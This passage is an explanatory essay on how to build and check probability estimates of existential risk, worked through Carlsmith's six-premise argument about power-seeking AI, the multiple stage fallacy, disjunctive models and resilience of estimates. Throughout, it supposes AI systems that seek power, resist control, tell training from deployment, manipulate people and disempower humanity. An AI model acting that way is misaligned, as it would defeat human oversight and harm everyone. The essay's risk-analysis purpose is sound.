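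One doubt about the fourth premise is why anyone would use a dangerous system. Carlsmith remarks in the talk that if a cleaning robot killed the cat in every household that bought one, the maker would soon recall it. He puts the probability that the premise is false at 35%, because smaller accidents might already have prompted a response, the systems might have limited aims or abilities, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But there are many developers, some much less careful than others, and he is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change.

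A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but a world that had suffered that much damage would still be a long way from losing control altogether, so Carlsmith gives the fifth premise only 40%. He notes that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and AI accidents might provoke a similar reaction. Still, he thinks a world that had let matters go so far would be in a dire position. He gives the sixth premise 95% and admits that he hasn't thought about it very much.

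He also reports two doubts about the argument as a whole. First, it describes "a very specific way things could go", and he has a general sense that such visions usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. Second, the friends and colleagues he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it, and so is he, since he chose to work on existential risk. He expects this to distort his judgement in ways that are difficult to correct.

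Carlsmith tried to allow for both doubts in his six credences, but only roughly, and readers can't tell how much this lowered his estimate. Someone who shares the doubts and lowers his 5% further may be adjusting for them a second time. An author can prevent this by giving the estimate both before and after the adjustment.

### Putting in other numbers

Suppose a reader accepts all of Carlsmith's credences except the one on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. She thinks a dangerous system could easily pass its tests, so she raises the third premise from 40% to 60%. The product becomes:

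65% × 80% × 60% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 7.7%

She doesn't need to redo the whole calculation, because 60% is one and a half times 40%, so the total also grows by half. If AI progress since 2021 has persuaded her to raise the first premise to 90% as well, her total rises to 10.7%. She would then think the risk about twice as high as Carlsmith did in 2021, and she could say exactly which two judgements account for the difference.

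If she raised her probability for the first premise because she expects APS systems soon, she should also check her 60% for the third. Carlsmith's 40% took some account of the fifty years he thought researchers might have to learn how to make these systems safe. With less time, her 60% may be too low. A change to an early step can alter the conditions that later steps assume, and a reader can multiply the probabilities without noticing.

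Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the premises when he reviewed the report for the Alignment Newsletter. Without looking at Carlsmith's numbers, he got an overall estimate of 3%. He then decided that his probability for the fourth premise was too low, and raised the overall estimate to something more like 4%. If he changed nothing else, he must have raised that premise by about a third, for example from 45% to 60%. He attributed most of his remaining difference from Carlsmith to being more optimistic about remedies, though he called such differences tiny compared with the overall uncertainty. Shah could do this quickly because somebody else had already chosen the steps, and correcting a flawed model is much easier than making one, as the forum post *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* puts it.

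### Finding the steps that matter most

In a product, doubling or halving any one factor does the same to the result. The steps differ in how far each could reasonably move. Setting one step to 100% and recalculating with the others unchanged quickly shows the most that step could raise the result.

Raising either of Carlsmith's 40% premises to certainty increases the total from 5.1% to 12.8%. Doing the same to either of the 65% premises gives 7.9%, and making strong incentives certain gives 6.4%. Making the last premise certain, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, gives only 5.4%. So a critic who thinks Carlsmith's total was far too low has most to gain by arguing about how hard safe systems are to build, or about whether society would contain the damage.

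A critic who thinks the total is too high needs to test lower values for the premises. The last premise has little room to rise but a lot of room to fall, and Carlsmith says little in its defence. His later post, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reports that a group of superforecasters gave it 40% in 2023. That change alone lowers his total from 5.1% to 2.2%. He considers the premise largely a matter of ethics, on which he is less inclined to defer to forecasters. Still, the example shows that an author should test each step in both directions, using values that some informed person might hold.

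An error of a given size also changes the total more when it is in a smaller factor. Adding ten percentage points to one of the 40% premises raises the total by a quarter, to 6.4%. Adding ten points to the 80% premise raises it by an eighth, to 5.8%. If an author's grounds for both numbers are equally vague, further work is better spent on the smaller one.

Readers who change one step at a time can miss a weakness that several steps share. Thorstad points out that the leading arguments for the third and fourth premises both appeal to "instrumental convergence", roughly the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so many different agents will seek it. He objects that an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other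 people's welfare. Defenders of the argument have to show that AI systems would want power so badly that they would be willing to disempower humanity to get it.

A reader who finds this persuasive should lower the probabilities of both premises. Halving both reduces the total to a quarter of its original value, or 1.3%, while halving only one reduces it to 2.6%. Authors can therefore help by saying which steps depend on the same reason, so that readers can change them together.

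### Steps that people can judge separately

A good step is one that a specialist can assess without settling the other steps, as the historian and the virologist could with the pandemic estimate. For example, an economist can judge whether companies would have strong reasons to build APS systems.

Critics have used Carlsmith's premises in this way. Thorstad sorts objections by the premise they dispute. Some writers dispute the first premise because they doubt that such powerful systems will be feasible by 2070. The last premise is disputed by philosophers who deny that a future without humans would be worse. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises, though not exactly. For instance, the review claims that some AI systems will be aware that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or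 in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) aims to identify claims that people can investigate separately, while keeping in view the extra argument needed to get from those claims to a permanent loss.

Merging steps makes an estimate quicker to fill in but harder to check. In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises. He gives 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to dangerous ones then disempowering humans on an existentially catastrophic scale. The product is again about 5%. But the 20% covers whether the systems do serious damage, whether anyone stops them and how bad the outcome would be. A reader who is confident that governments would contain an early disaster would lower the 20%, but she has to guess by how much.

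Removing a step can also change the meaning of the remaining steps. In the shorter version, Carlsmith gives the alignment premise 35%, compared with 40% in the longer version, because the premise no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. He thinks a dangerous system is less likely to look worth using without those incentives.

### Steps that mark a real uncertainty

A step adds little if nearly everyone would give it a probability of 99%, or if the answer would hardly change the final estimate. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much a question adds. Working for the Forecasting Research Institute, they asked 21 experts and three superforecasters to name events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and asked forecasters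 to rate many of them.

The rating, called value of information, measures how far a person expects the answer to a question to move their final estimate. It depends on how much each answer would change the estimate and how likely that answer is. A question scores low if it is about an event that would greatly change the person's view of the risk but that they think is almost impossible, or about a likely event that would barely change their view.

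For a group of experts who were worried about AI, an especially informative question about 2050 and later was whether there would still be no AI system by 2070 that both had broad, human-like abilities and passed tests of alignment. On average, they put the chance of having no such system at 46% and thought that outcome would make extinction about 1.5 times as likely. The sample was too small to rank the questions reliably, but this one is useful because its answer is uncertain and either answer would change the estimate.

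Carlsmith's two 40% premises have the same features. If either is false, catastrophe can't happen by this route, and he thought each had a substantial chance of being true. He had little doubt about his last premise, which he put at 95%, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, and stating it allowed the superforecasters to disagree. An author can keep a step like this for readers who may doubt it.

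### Loose wording and narrow wording

A step also has to be defined well enough for people to dispute it. Carlsmith admits that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, since no referee could say exactly when incentives become "strong" or when one kind of system becomes "much harder" to build than another. Two people who give a premise different probabilities may be interpreting it differently. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness" could be defined in two ways. Carlsmith thinks that a person working alone can keep to one interpretation, and that the overall claim of permanent disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than the steps leading to it.

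He encourages others to write more exact versions, but warns that too much precision can artificially narrow the range of scenarios. McCaslin and colleagues faced the same problem when they tried to turn experts' ideas into questions that were easy to verify but kept the experts' meaning. One of their questions asks whether AI systems will take certain kinds of administrative power away from people by 2030. Among other things, it counts a case in which they prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A referee could check whether this had happened, but AI systems that kept 4% of citizens from voting in each of ten countries would not meet the threshold, although most people would find this at least as alarming. If an author used such a question as a step in a chain, the product of the probabilities would leave out these near misses and be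 too low.

A precise threshold does less harm when nearly every route to the catastrophe would cross it anyway. Carlsmith's fourth premise, for example, uses a figure of $1 trillion in damage. The figure makes the premise easier to judge, and AI systems that disempowered humanity would almost certainly do more damage than that, so it excludes very little. The second premise is worded more loosely but excludes more because, as Carlsmith points out, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

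*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. A question about the next few years can have a clear answer but may reveal little about the long-run danger, while the most relevant questions may take decades to resolve. The paper recommends a mixture of both kinds of question.

Someone estimating a risk can follow this advice by keeping a broadly worded step in the chain and using narrower questions as evidence about it. For Carlsmith's fourth premise, they could use McCaslin and colleagues' question of whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost more than $5 million, after it has hacked into other systems, manipulated people or sought power in a similar way. If that happened, a reader would have reason to raise the 65%. If the system had cost only $4 million,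 the question would resolve as "no", but the reader could still take the incident into account.

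## How can the structure itself mislead, and how are missing scenarios found?

A reader who replaces every number in Carlsmith's chain still inherits his choice of steps, which also affects the answer. If a catastrophe requires ten things to happen and a reader gives each an 80% chance, the product is 11%. At 95% each, it is 60%. Few people could say whether their confidence in a claim about the 2060s is nearer 80% or 95%.

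Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book with Nate Soares prompted Gowers's post, calls the resulting mistake the "multiple stage fallacy". *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes how it happens. People avoid very high probabilities because they sound overconfident, so their answers drift towards the middle. They also find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if all the earlier steps had come true, so they set the later probabilities too low. Each extra step then lowers the product further, so someone who wants a low answer can get one by adding steps.

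### Six stages for Donald Trump

The standard example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from the early free-for-all, through the first state contests, to a possible fight at the party convention. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes his explanation that a 50% chance at each stage gives 2% (the exact product is 1.6%).

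By late March 2016 Trump had survived four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied 50% × 50%, or 25%. Arbital allows that a low estimate in advance may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people. The 25% is harder to defend, because a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

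To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in August 2015 there was a 90% chance that Trump was a novelty candidate and a 10% chance that he was a strong one. A novelty candidate has a 45% chance of surviving each stage, and a strong one has a 95% chance. Trump's chance of surviving the first stage is then 50%, the same as Silver's figure. But his chance of surviving all six is 8%, about five times Silver's figure, because each stage he survives makes it more likely that he was a strong candidate. After he survives four stages, the probability that he is strong has risen from 10% to 69%, and his chance of surviving the last two is 68%. That is closer to the markets' 75% than to the 25% implied by a 50% chance at each stage.

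Silver's list also contained a stage that Trump could skip. He won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. Because each stage was given a 50% chance, removing the sixth doubles the estimate to 3.1%.

In a retrospective quoted in the discussion thread *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver judged that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. One nomination can't prove that 2% was too low, because unlikely things sometimes happen. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver mainly blamed the lack of a statistical model. The 2% was a subjective judgement written as a percentage, which made it look more precise than it was. He had not built a model because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and the data are patchy. People who estimate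 existential risk have even less data.

### Some events really do need many steps

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death, would lead to their revival. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that his probability for each step already assumed success at the earlier ones. He also said he had not been looking for a low answer, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided before building the model how high the probability must be for him to sign up. He conceded that it is hard to properly imagine a long run of surprising successes. But he argued that multiplying the rates at each step, as people often do to estimate how many visitors will become customers, works much better than guessing the overall rate.

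Kaufman's example is good evidence that multiplication is not itself a mistake. It is weaker evidence for estimates of existential risk, whose probabilities can't be measured the way a business measures its rates on last month's visitors.

Carlsmith warns that a short argument can also mislead, because a forecast with few premises, or none, may conceal how many things have to happen. In a written exchange with Soares, he gave the example of a prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. That prediction does need to be split into steps. He thinks every argument requires a certain number of separate things to be true, and that a good formulation has exactly that many premises. If one underlying fact makes several steps more likely, it should become its own step. In a forecast of whether Trump would win the nomination, that step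 might be whether he was a very effective campaigner, with some probability left for his winning even if he was not.

Carlsmith tried two remedies. He wrote a three-premise version of the argument, which could show whether the number of steps was lowering his estimate. He also reworded the argument positively, so that readers would judge the probability that each part of the danger does not appear. Some people give low probabilities to whatever claim is in front of them because they think scepticism is more respectable. This habit lowers the estimate of catastrophe under the original wording but raises it under the positive one.

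His own answers hardly changed, and the positive versions gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This is weak evidence that he had avoided the bias, because he had deliberately made his probabilities consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias. It would be more informative for someone new to the argument, who could answer one version before seeing the other.

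The danger is clearest for a reader who has no idea and answers 50% to everything:

| What the reader judges, at 50% each | Implied chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Six things that must all happen for a catastrophe | 1.6% |
| Three things that must all happen for a catastrophe | 12.5% |
| Three things that must all go right for survival | 87.5% |

The reader has expressed the same ignorance each time, and whoever wrote the list has supplied the answer.

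### Many routes to disaster, or many conditions for survival

In a "conjunctive" model like Carlsmith's, catastrophe happens only if every condition holds, whereas in a "disjunctive" model any one of several conditions is enough. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith as its example of the first and Soares as its example of the second.

For separate routes that are independent of each other, the easiest way to find the total risk is to calculate the chance of avoiding them all:

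P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P(first)) × (1 − P(second)) × …

If five independent routes to existential catastrophe each have a 5% probability, the total risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Someone who studied only one route might publish an estimate of 5%, which would be right for that route but leave out most of the total risk.

Soares (2021) argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith had the structure the wrong way round. In Carlsmith's chain, humanity survives if any step fails, but Soares thinks survival requires many things to go right. He listed some of them in a later post. Someone must have a workable plan for using advanced AI to stop anyone else from destroying the world. Researchers must solve the technical problems in time, mostly without a dangerous system to practise on. And the organisation that develops advanced AI first must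 recognise a false solution, notice warning signs and keep its methods from leaking.

The strength of this objection depends on how separate the requirements are. Five 5% routes would total 25% if no two could occur together, but only 5% if one shared cause always produced all five. Soares accepts that his requirements are linked, because a world competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Humanity's chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances. He isn't reassured, because he thinks governments showed little of this general competence during the COVID-19 pandemic.

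Long lists of requirements can also make success look impossible when it isn't. If 24 independent problems each have a 95% chance of being solved, the chance of solving them all is only 29%. The engineers who built image generators could have listed hands, birds and pleasing colours as separate problems, yet general improvements dealt with many of these together. But those engineers could try again after a generator drew a hand with six fingers, while Soares expects that a first serious failure with superhuman AI may leave no chance to try again.

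Every route to disaster also has steps of its own. One reader of Soares's later post complained that he treated it as nearly certain that an early AI system out of human control would defeat humanity, without listing this as a premise. The same reluctance to give extreme probabilities that can shrink an estimate with many steps can also inflate one with many routes. If five routes each have a true probability of 1%, the total is 4.9%, but a reader who feels that anything below 5% is overconfident will give each route 5% and get 23%.

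One way to test a chain is to ask, for each step, whether the catastrophe could happen without it. Carlsmith did this in his reply to Soares and found the main gaps at the second and third steps, since people might build dangerous systems without strong incentives, or make mistakes that leave systems unsafe even though safe ones were easy to build. He did not think such cases accounted for close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

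Soares proposed a different check, writing out what catastrophe requires and what survival requires, then reconciling the two accounts. Reluctance to assign high probabilities to the requirements lowers the risk estimate from the first account and raises the estimate from the second. If the two accounts imply risks of 10% and 80%, a reader can tell that the structure is determining the result. Carlsmith found the idea helpful but thought that few requirements for survival are absolute. For example, a fairly incompetent research community might still succeed if the technical problem turned out to be easy.

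Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2022, made a related objection. He thought Carlsmith's steps, which describe how a disaster unfolds, lead readers to picture one dangerous system instead of asking how the world could become lastingly safe from all such systems. If twenty developers each had an independent 3% chance of causing the catastrophe, for example, a reader picturing a typical developer would think of 3%, but the chance that at least one of them causes it would be 46%.

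Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing well-behaved AI and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that the report could have emphasized more the need to reach a point where nobody releases such systems. Lifland answered that one can ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent catastrophe without asking whether they are ideal. That question is worth adding to any estimate with a deadline, because a world that reaches 2070 by repeated luck counts as safe in Carlsmith's chain even if the danger is just as great in 2071. But the objection doesn't identify an error in the arithmetic, since Carlsmith's fourth step covers all the systems in use, and he mentions the large number of developers when he explains his 65%.

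### Searching for what the list leaves out

An author who has spent months on one chain can easily miss other routes to disaster. Assuming that the disaster has already happened and working backwards can help reveal them. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) does this for AI. It points out that restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted groups may reduce some dangers while increasing the danger that a few people gain too much power, and that distributing AI widely may do the opposite. An author who lowers the probability of one scenario because of an expected policy may therefore have reason to raise the probability of another.

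A more systematic method is to divide all the possibilities with a yes-or-no question. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) does this for events in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. It separates unintentional from intentional killing, then divides intentional killing by whether the intention belonged to a state, another institution, individuals or an AI system. An event that fits several of these five categories goes into the first one it matches, so nothing is counted twice.

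They describe a possible scenario for each human source of danger. In the unintentional case, machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. In another, states' automated defences respond to each other's border violations, and this escalates into war. In a third, a robotics company fighting its government vaccinates its own staff and then releases a pathogen. Carlsmith's chain covers none of these as they stand, because he deliberately left out cases where AI empowers people in harmful ways and cases where badly designed AI causes a catastrophe without seeking power. Anyone using his 5% as an estimate of all existential risk from AI would have to add the risk from these cases.

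An exhaustive classification covers only what its definition includes. Critch and Tsimerman classify ways of killing people, and say that they leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. A permanent dictatorship that kept people alive would also fall outside all five categories, though many people would call it an existential catastrophe. Readers may also estimate the probability of an example scenario instead of the whole category. The scenario of the company with the vaccine is very specific and deserves a low probability, but its category includes every way an institution could intentionally cause such deaths.

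The order of the categories also affects their shares. AI's own intentions come last, so that category includes only what the other four have not already covered. A different order would not change the total, but it could make AI's share look much larger or smaller, so the shares are a poor guide to which danger is greatest.

With any classification, an author can include a residual branch, which is an explicit probability for scenarios that nobody has described. Carlsmith would add "maybe" a percentage point or two to his 5% for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. This implies that his chain of premises covers roughly 70% to 85% of the risk from power-seeking. He calls the adjustment especially unprincipled, but publishing it lets a reader who thinks the chain covers only half of that risk double his 5% to 10%.

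A residual can be large even after a careful search. In 2024 seven forecasters from the group Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of various events would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten, a threshold far short of existential catastrophe. They considered events ranging from war to alien invasion, and still gave 21% to "the unexpected", almost as much as they gave to war (23%) or a natural pandemic (22%). One of them suggested improving such guesses by counting how many past catastrophes would have been missing from a list made beforehand.

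Authors need to be careful where they put the residual, the allowance for the unknown. In the first version of his cryonics estimate, Kaufman had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for unnamed reasons. He corrected this after a reader pointed it out. An author who adds an allowance at each of six steps, and another at the end, should check their combined effect.

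### Counting the same event twice

Categories can overlap as well as leave gaps. In Samotsvety's table, if a country used a biological weapon invented by AI during a third world war, the event would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. The row for war in general also includes everything in the row for world war. The forecasters explain that one event can count in several rows, and this does no harm if readers look at one row at a time. But adding up the whole column gives about 98%. Treating the rows as independent gives 66%, and leaving out the world war row lowers this to 61%. The true total is probably lower, since AI and war overlap in other ways.

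For two categories, the correction is to subtract the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The forecasters gave war 23% and AI 10%. If half of the AI catastrophes would also be wars, the chance of at least one is 28%, whereas adding the two figures gives 33%.

Overlap between categories can also create a false disagreement. The forecasters' answers for AI ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, and the chance of a million deaths in a year at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it did not. This gives an overall chance of 40%, which explicitly includes wars fought with AI. Another forecaster was unsure whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI category. Some of the range may therefore reflect different ideas of what to count. An author can prevent this by assigning each overlapping case to one category before anyone gives a number.

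### When the model is wrong

A model that lists every scenario can still rest on a false theory, a bad simplification or an arithmetic mistake. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American designers assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. The lithium did react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for such mistakes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A calculated probability is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability also includes the disasters that could happen if it is not:

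P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(unsound) × P(disaster if unsound)

Suppose a model gives a 1% risk, the author is 90% confident that the model is sound, and the risk would be 20% if it were not. The total risk is then 90% × 1% + 10% × 20%, or 2.9%. More than two thirds of this comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so refining the 1% would address only the smaller part of the estimate.

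The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, gives an example where this correction would be far larger than the original figure. Researchers had collected data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found that deaths per attack followed a power law, meaning that larger attacks become rarer at a steady rate. titotal extends the curve to the whole human population and gets a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next fifty years, but offers this number as a warning and advises readers not to take it very seriously.

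The data cover about three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and the extension covers seven more, so the thousands of recorded attacks provide very little evidence about one large enough to be an existential catastrophe. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller. The slope also varied considerably during the fifty years, and future weapons could change it again. If there is even a 1% chance that the curve is badly misleading, and the risk in that case is 1 in 100,000, that possibility alone contributes 1 in 10 million, over thirty times the original estimate.

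One weakness of the formula is that its fallback figure, the risk if the model is unsound, is usually a guess. In the first example, replacing the 20% with 2% reduces the total from 2.9% to 1.1%. titotal describes a man who knows little about supervolcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years at 5%, because anything lower would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If an author avoids low fallback figures for the same reason, every small risk will come out large. The fallback figure needs its own support, such as an older method of estimating the same risk or the record of similar disasters.

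Allowing for model error can also lower an estimate. With the same 90% confidence and the same fallback of 20%, a model estimate of 77% becomes a total of 71%. Scenarios outside a sound model still need a separate residual branch, but an author who has already included them in the fallback figure should not add them again.

### A recent estimate in five stages

A blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offered a staged estimate in reply to its authors, who think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like today's methods. The reviewer named five things that could stop AI with the wrong aims from killing or disempowering everyone. Each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed:

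| Safeguard | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Roughly today's training methods produce safe ones | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better methods that do | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the technology down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The chance of failure at all five stages is 2.6%. The reviewer regards the number of doubtful stages as a reason for a low estimate, and notes that even a 90% chance of failure at each stage gives only a 59% chance of failure at all five. Yudkowsky's reply to Silver applies here as well, since dividing anything into enough parts would cast the same doubt on it. But all five stages belong in the estimate, because success at any one of them would prevent this particular catastrophe. The important question is whether the later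 probabilities take enough account of the earlier failures.

The second and third safeguards look closely linked. The reviewer expects ordinary training to work largely because developers can reward good behaviour in many settings and read the reasoning that AI systems write down. Much of the optimism about better methods depends on the same tools. If ordinary training had failed catastrophically, these tools would probably be less reliable than they seem now. Lowering better methods' chance of success from 70% to 40% doubles the total to 5.2%.

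Soares and Yudkowsky dispute the fourth safeguard. They expect any AI that bungles an attack to be much less capable than one that could win, so the incident may not lead people to stop the more dangerous work. After an attack by terrorists using AI, for example, companies might call for limits on everyone else's research and continue their own. The reviewer finds this implausible if millions have died, and points to the closing of nuclear plants after Chernobyl. Even so, the reviewer ends the discussion of this stage by putting the odds that the safeguard works at roughly 50%. Using that figure instead of the 60% in the list would raise the total to 3.2%.

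Lifland's question about lasting safety also applies here, because a shutdown prevents the catastrophe only while it lasts. If shutdowns follow near misses 60% of the time but only half of them last, the safeguard works 30% of the time, and the total becomes 4.5%. If the lower figure for better methods is used as well, the total becomes 9.1%.

The largest addition requires no change to the five stages. Separately from the 2.6%, the reviewer gives about an 8% chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If the two figures don't overlap, the total is a little over 10%, so quoting 2.6% as this reviewer's estimate of the danger from AI leaves out about three quarters of it.

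## How should an author show how firm the number is?

Two plausible changes raised the reviewer's estimate from 2.6% to 9.1%. An author who knows that a figure could easily move that far needs a way to tell readers. Authors commonly round the figure, give a range, test other inputs, publish a full probability distribution, or say how much they expect their estimate to change. Readers learn different things from each method, and they sometimes learn less than they think.

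### Rounding and ranges

Carlsmith's six credences multiply to 5.1%, which he reported as "~5%". Rounding a final result like this does no harm, but rounding the inputs is riskier. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points would turn a 4% risk into zero, and it could also have shifted Carlsmith's total noticeably. Three of his credences, the two at 65% and the one at 95%, lie halfway between tens. Rounding those up gives a total of 6.3%, and rounding them down gives 4.1%.

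Rounding is also a poor way to show doubt. A reader who sees "10%" can't tell whether the author worked hard and happened to get 10%, or guessed and would have accepted 5% or 20% just as readily.

A range is more informative if the author says what produced it. A footnote in Carlsmith's report gives two ranges. His total rose from about 1% to about 40% when he switched from low estimates for all the premises to high ones. His central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

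The range from 1% to 40% comes from a sensitivity test, and it is wide because moderate differences compound over six steps. Raising the probability of every step from 46% to 86% raises the result from about 1% to 40%. The test doesn't show how likely the extremes are. If the premises were independent, and each had a one-in-ten chance of being as low as its low estimate, all six would be that low only one time in a million. But one error could affect several of them. If Carlsmith was too optimistic about human competence in general, for example, several of his credences would be too low. He also drew each premise's probability at random from a distribution, which gave a narrower range, but he warned that this missed some of the correlations.

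His range from 1% to 10%, like Christiano's day-to-day swings, measures how unsteady one person's judgement is, and it depends little on the inputs a critic might defend. An author can easily reduce that unsteadiness by making the estimate on several days and publishing the average.

Without the footnote, a reader might take "1% to 10%" for the result of a sensitivity test, or for the range in which Carlsmith expected his later estimates to fall. The second reading would have been wrong, because his estimate was above 10% about a year later.

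Some authors state how firm each bound is. Muehlhauser quotes Open Philanthropy's view that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". This suggests the organisation would be surprised if its estimate fell below 10% and very surprised if it fell below 1%. Like Hubinger's lower bound, the statement doesn't include a best guess.

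### Stating how far the number might move

In a July 2020 post, Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about forecasting, argued that authors should not make their numbers less precise to show uncertainty. Changing 12% to 10%, or to "fairly unlikely", discards part of the best guess and doesn't show readers how uncertain the author is. Lewis would keep the 12% and add a statement of its resilience, or how little the author expects it to change with more evidence or thought. Someone who gives a 12% chance of famine in a country this year could add that five more hours of research would probably change the estimate by about six percentage points.

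Two claims can have the same probability but very different resilience. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and hours of study would hardly change that estimate. A person might also give a 50% chance that it is morning in a town they have never heard of, but a few seconds with a search engine would move that estimate to nearly 0% or 100%.

Lewis also had some evidence that rounding loses accuracy. In studies of forecasting tournaments, even mediocre forecasters scored worse when researchers rounded their forecasts to seven levels. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly hurt only superforecasters, though Lewis suspects that other people lose a little accuracy too and that the data are too noisy to show it. The questions were short-range, so the results don't prove that anyone can tell a 12% existential risk from a 10% one. His other argument is that rounding an input also distorts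 whatever is calculated from it. Rounding 12% to 10%, for example, makes any product that uses it one sixth lower.

Readers of the post worried that an exact figure implies expertise. A stranger in a pub who hears "12.4%" may assume the speaker has studied the question, even if a caveat follows. Lewis replied that "roughly 12%" might help, and accepted that a round number sometimes communicates better. An author publishing an estimate can use the round number in the summary and keep the exact inputs in the model.

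A statement of resilience is a judgement and could be wrong, but people can check it. This matters a great deal because nobody can score an estimate of human extinction against the outcome. If an author predicts that a month's work will move the estimate by no more than a factor of two, they can do the work and see whether it does.

### Does a vague belief have an exact number?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to give an exact figure at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) imagines someone who gives a 0.75 probability to more than four degrees of global warming by 2080, and asks "Why not 0.75001?" No evidence could decide between the two figures. On their view, a set of probabilities represents such a belief better than a single one does. The entry compares the set to a committee whose members each hold exact opinions. *Subjective Probabilities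 Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) quotes the statistician Peter Walley, who held that beliefs about a claim should be indeterminate when there is little evidence about it.

A statement of resilience answers part of this objection. The encyclopedia distinguishes the balance of evidence (how strongly the evidence favours one side) from its weight (how much evidence there is). A bare 50% conveys only the balance, but adding that the figure could easily move to 20% or 80% also conveys something about the weight.

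Asking for a best guess doesn't help an author who finds every figure between 1% and 20% equally reasonable. The author may invent one, and readers will anchor on it. Clifton argues in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* that most people, on reflection, would call it unreasonable to hold arbitrarily precise beliefs about many real questions. If that's right, the remaining question is how imprecise a belief should be in a particular case.

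Elga doubts that there is any plausible account of how imprecise beliefs should guide choices. Suppose someone's credence in a claim is the whole range from 10% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and another bet does the reverse. Each has an expected loss at one end of the range, so the person may decline both, although taking both would guarantee a $5 profit. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that his argument relies on overly strong assumptions, and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Admitting vagueness may also have a practical benefit, since Lyon (2017) presents data suggesting that a model of vague credences can help make combined estimates more accurate.

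The philosophical dispute remains open, but authors can publish honestly without resolving it. An author with a best guess should give it and say how resilient it is. An author with only a range should say that no figure in it seems better than the others. Because a funder comparing two grants may need a single number, that author can also say which figure they would use if they had to choose, and that the choice was partly arbitrary.

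### Which average?

An author with several models, or a distribution of results, will usually want to summarise them in one figure. The choice of summary can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose two equally plausible models estimate the same risk at 0.1% and 20%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%, but the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.4%.

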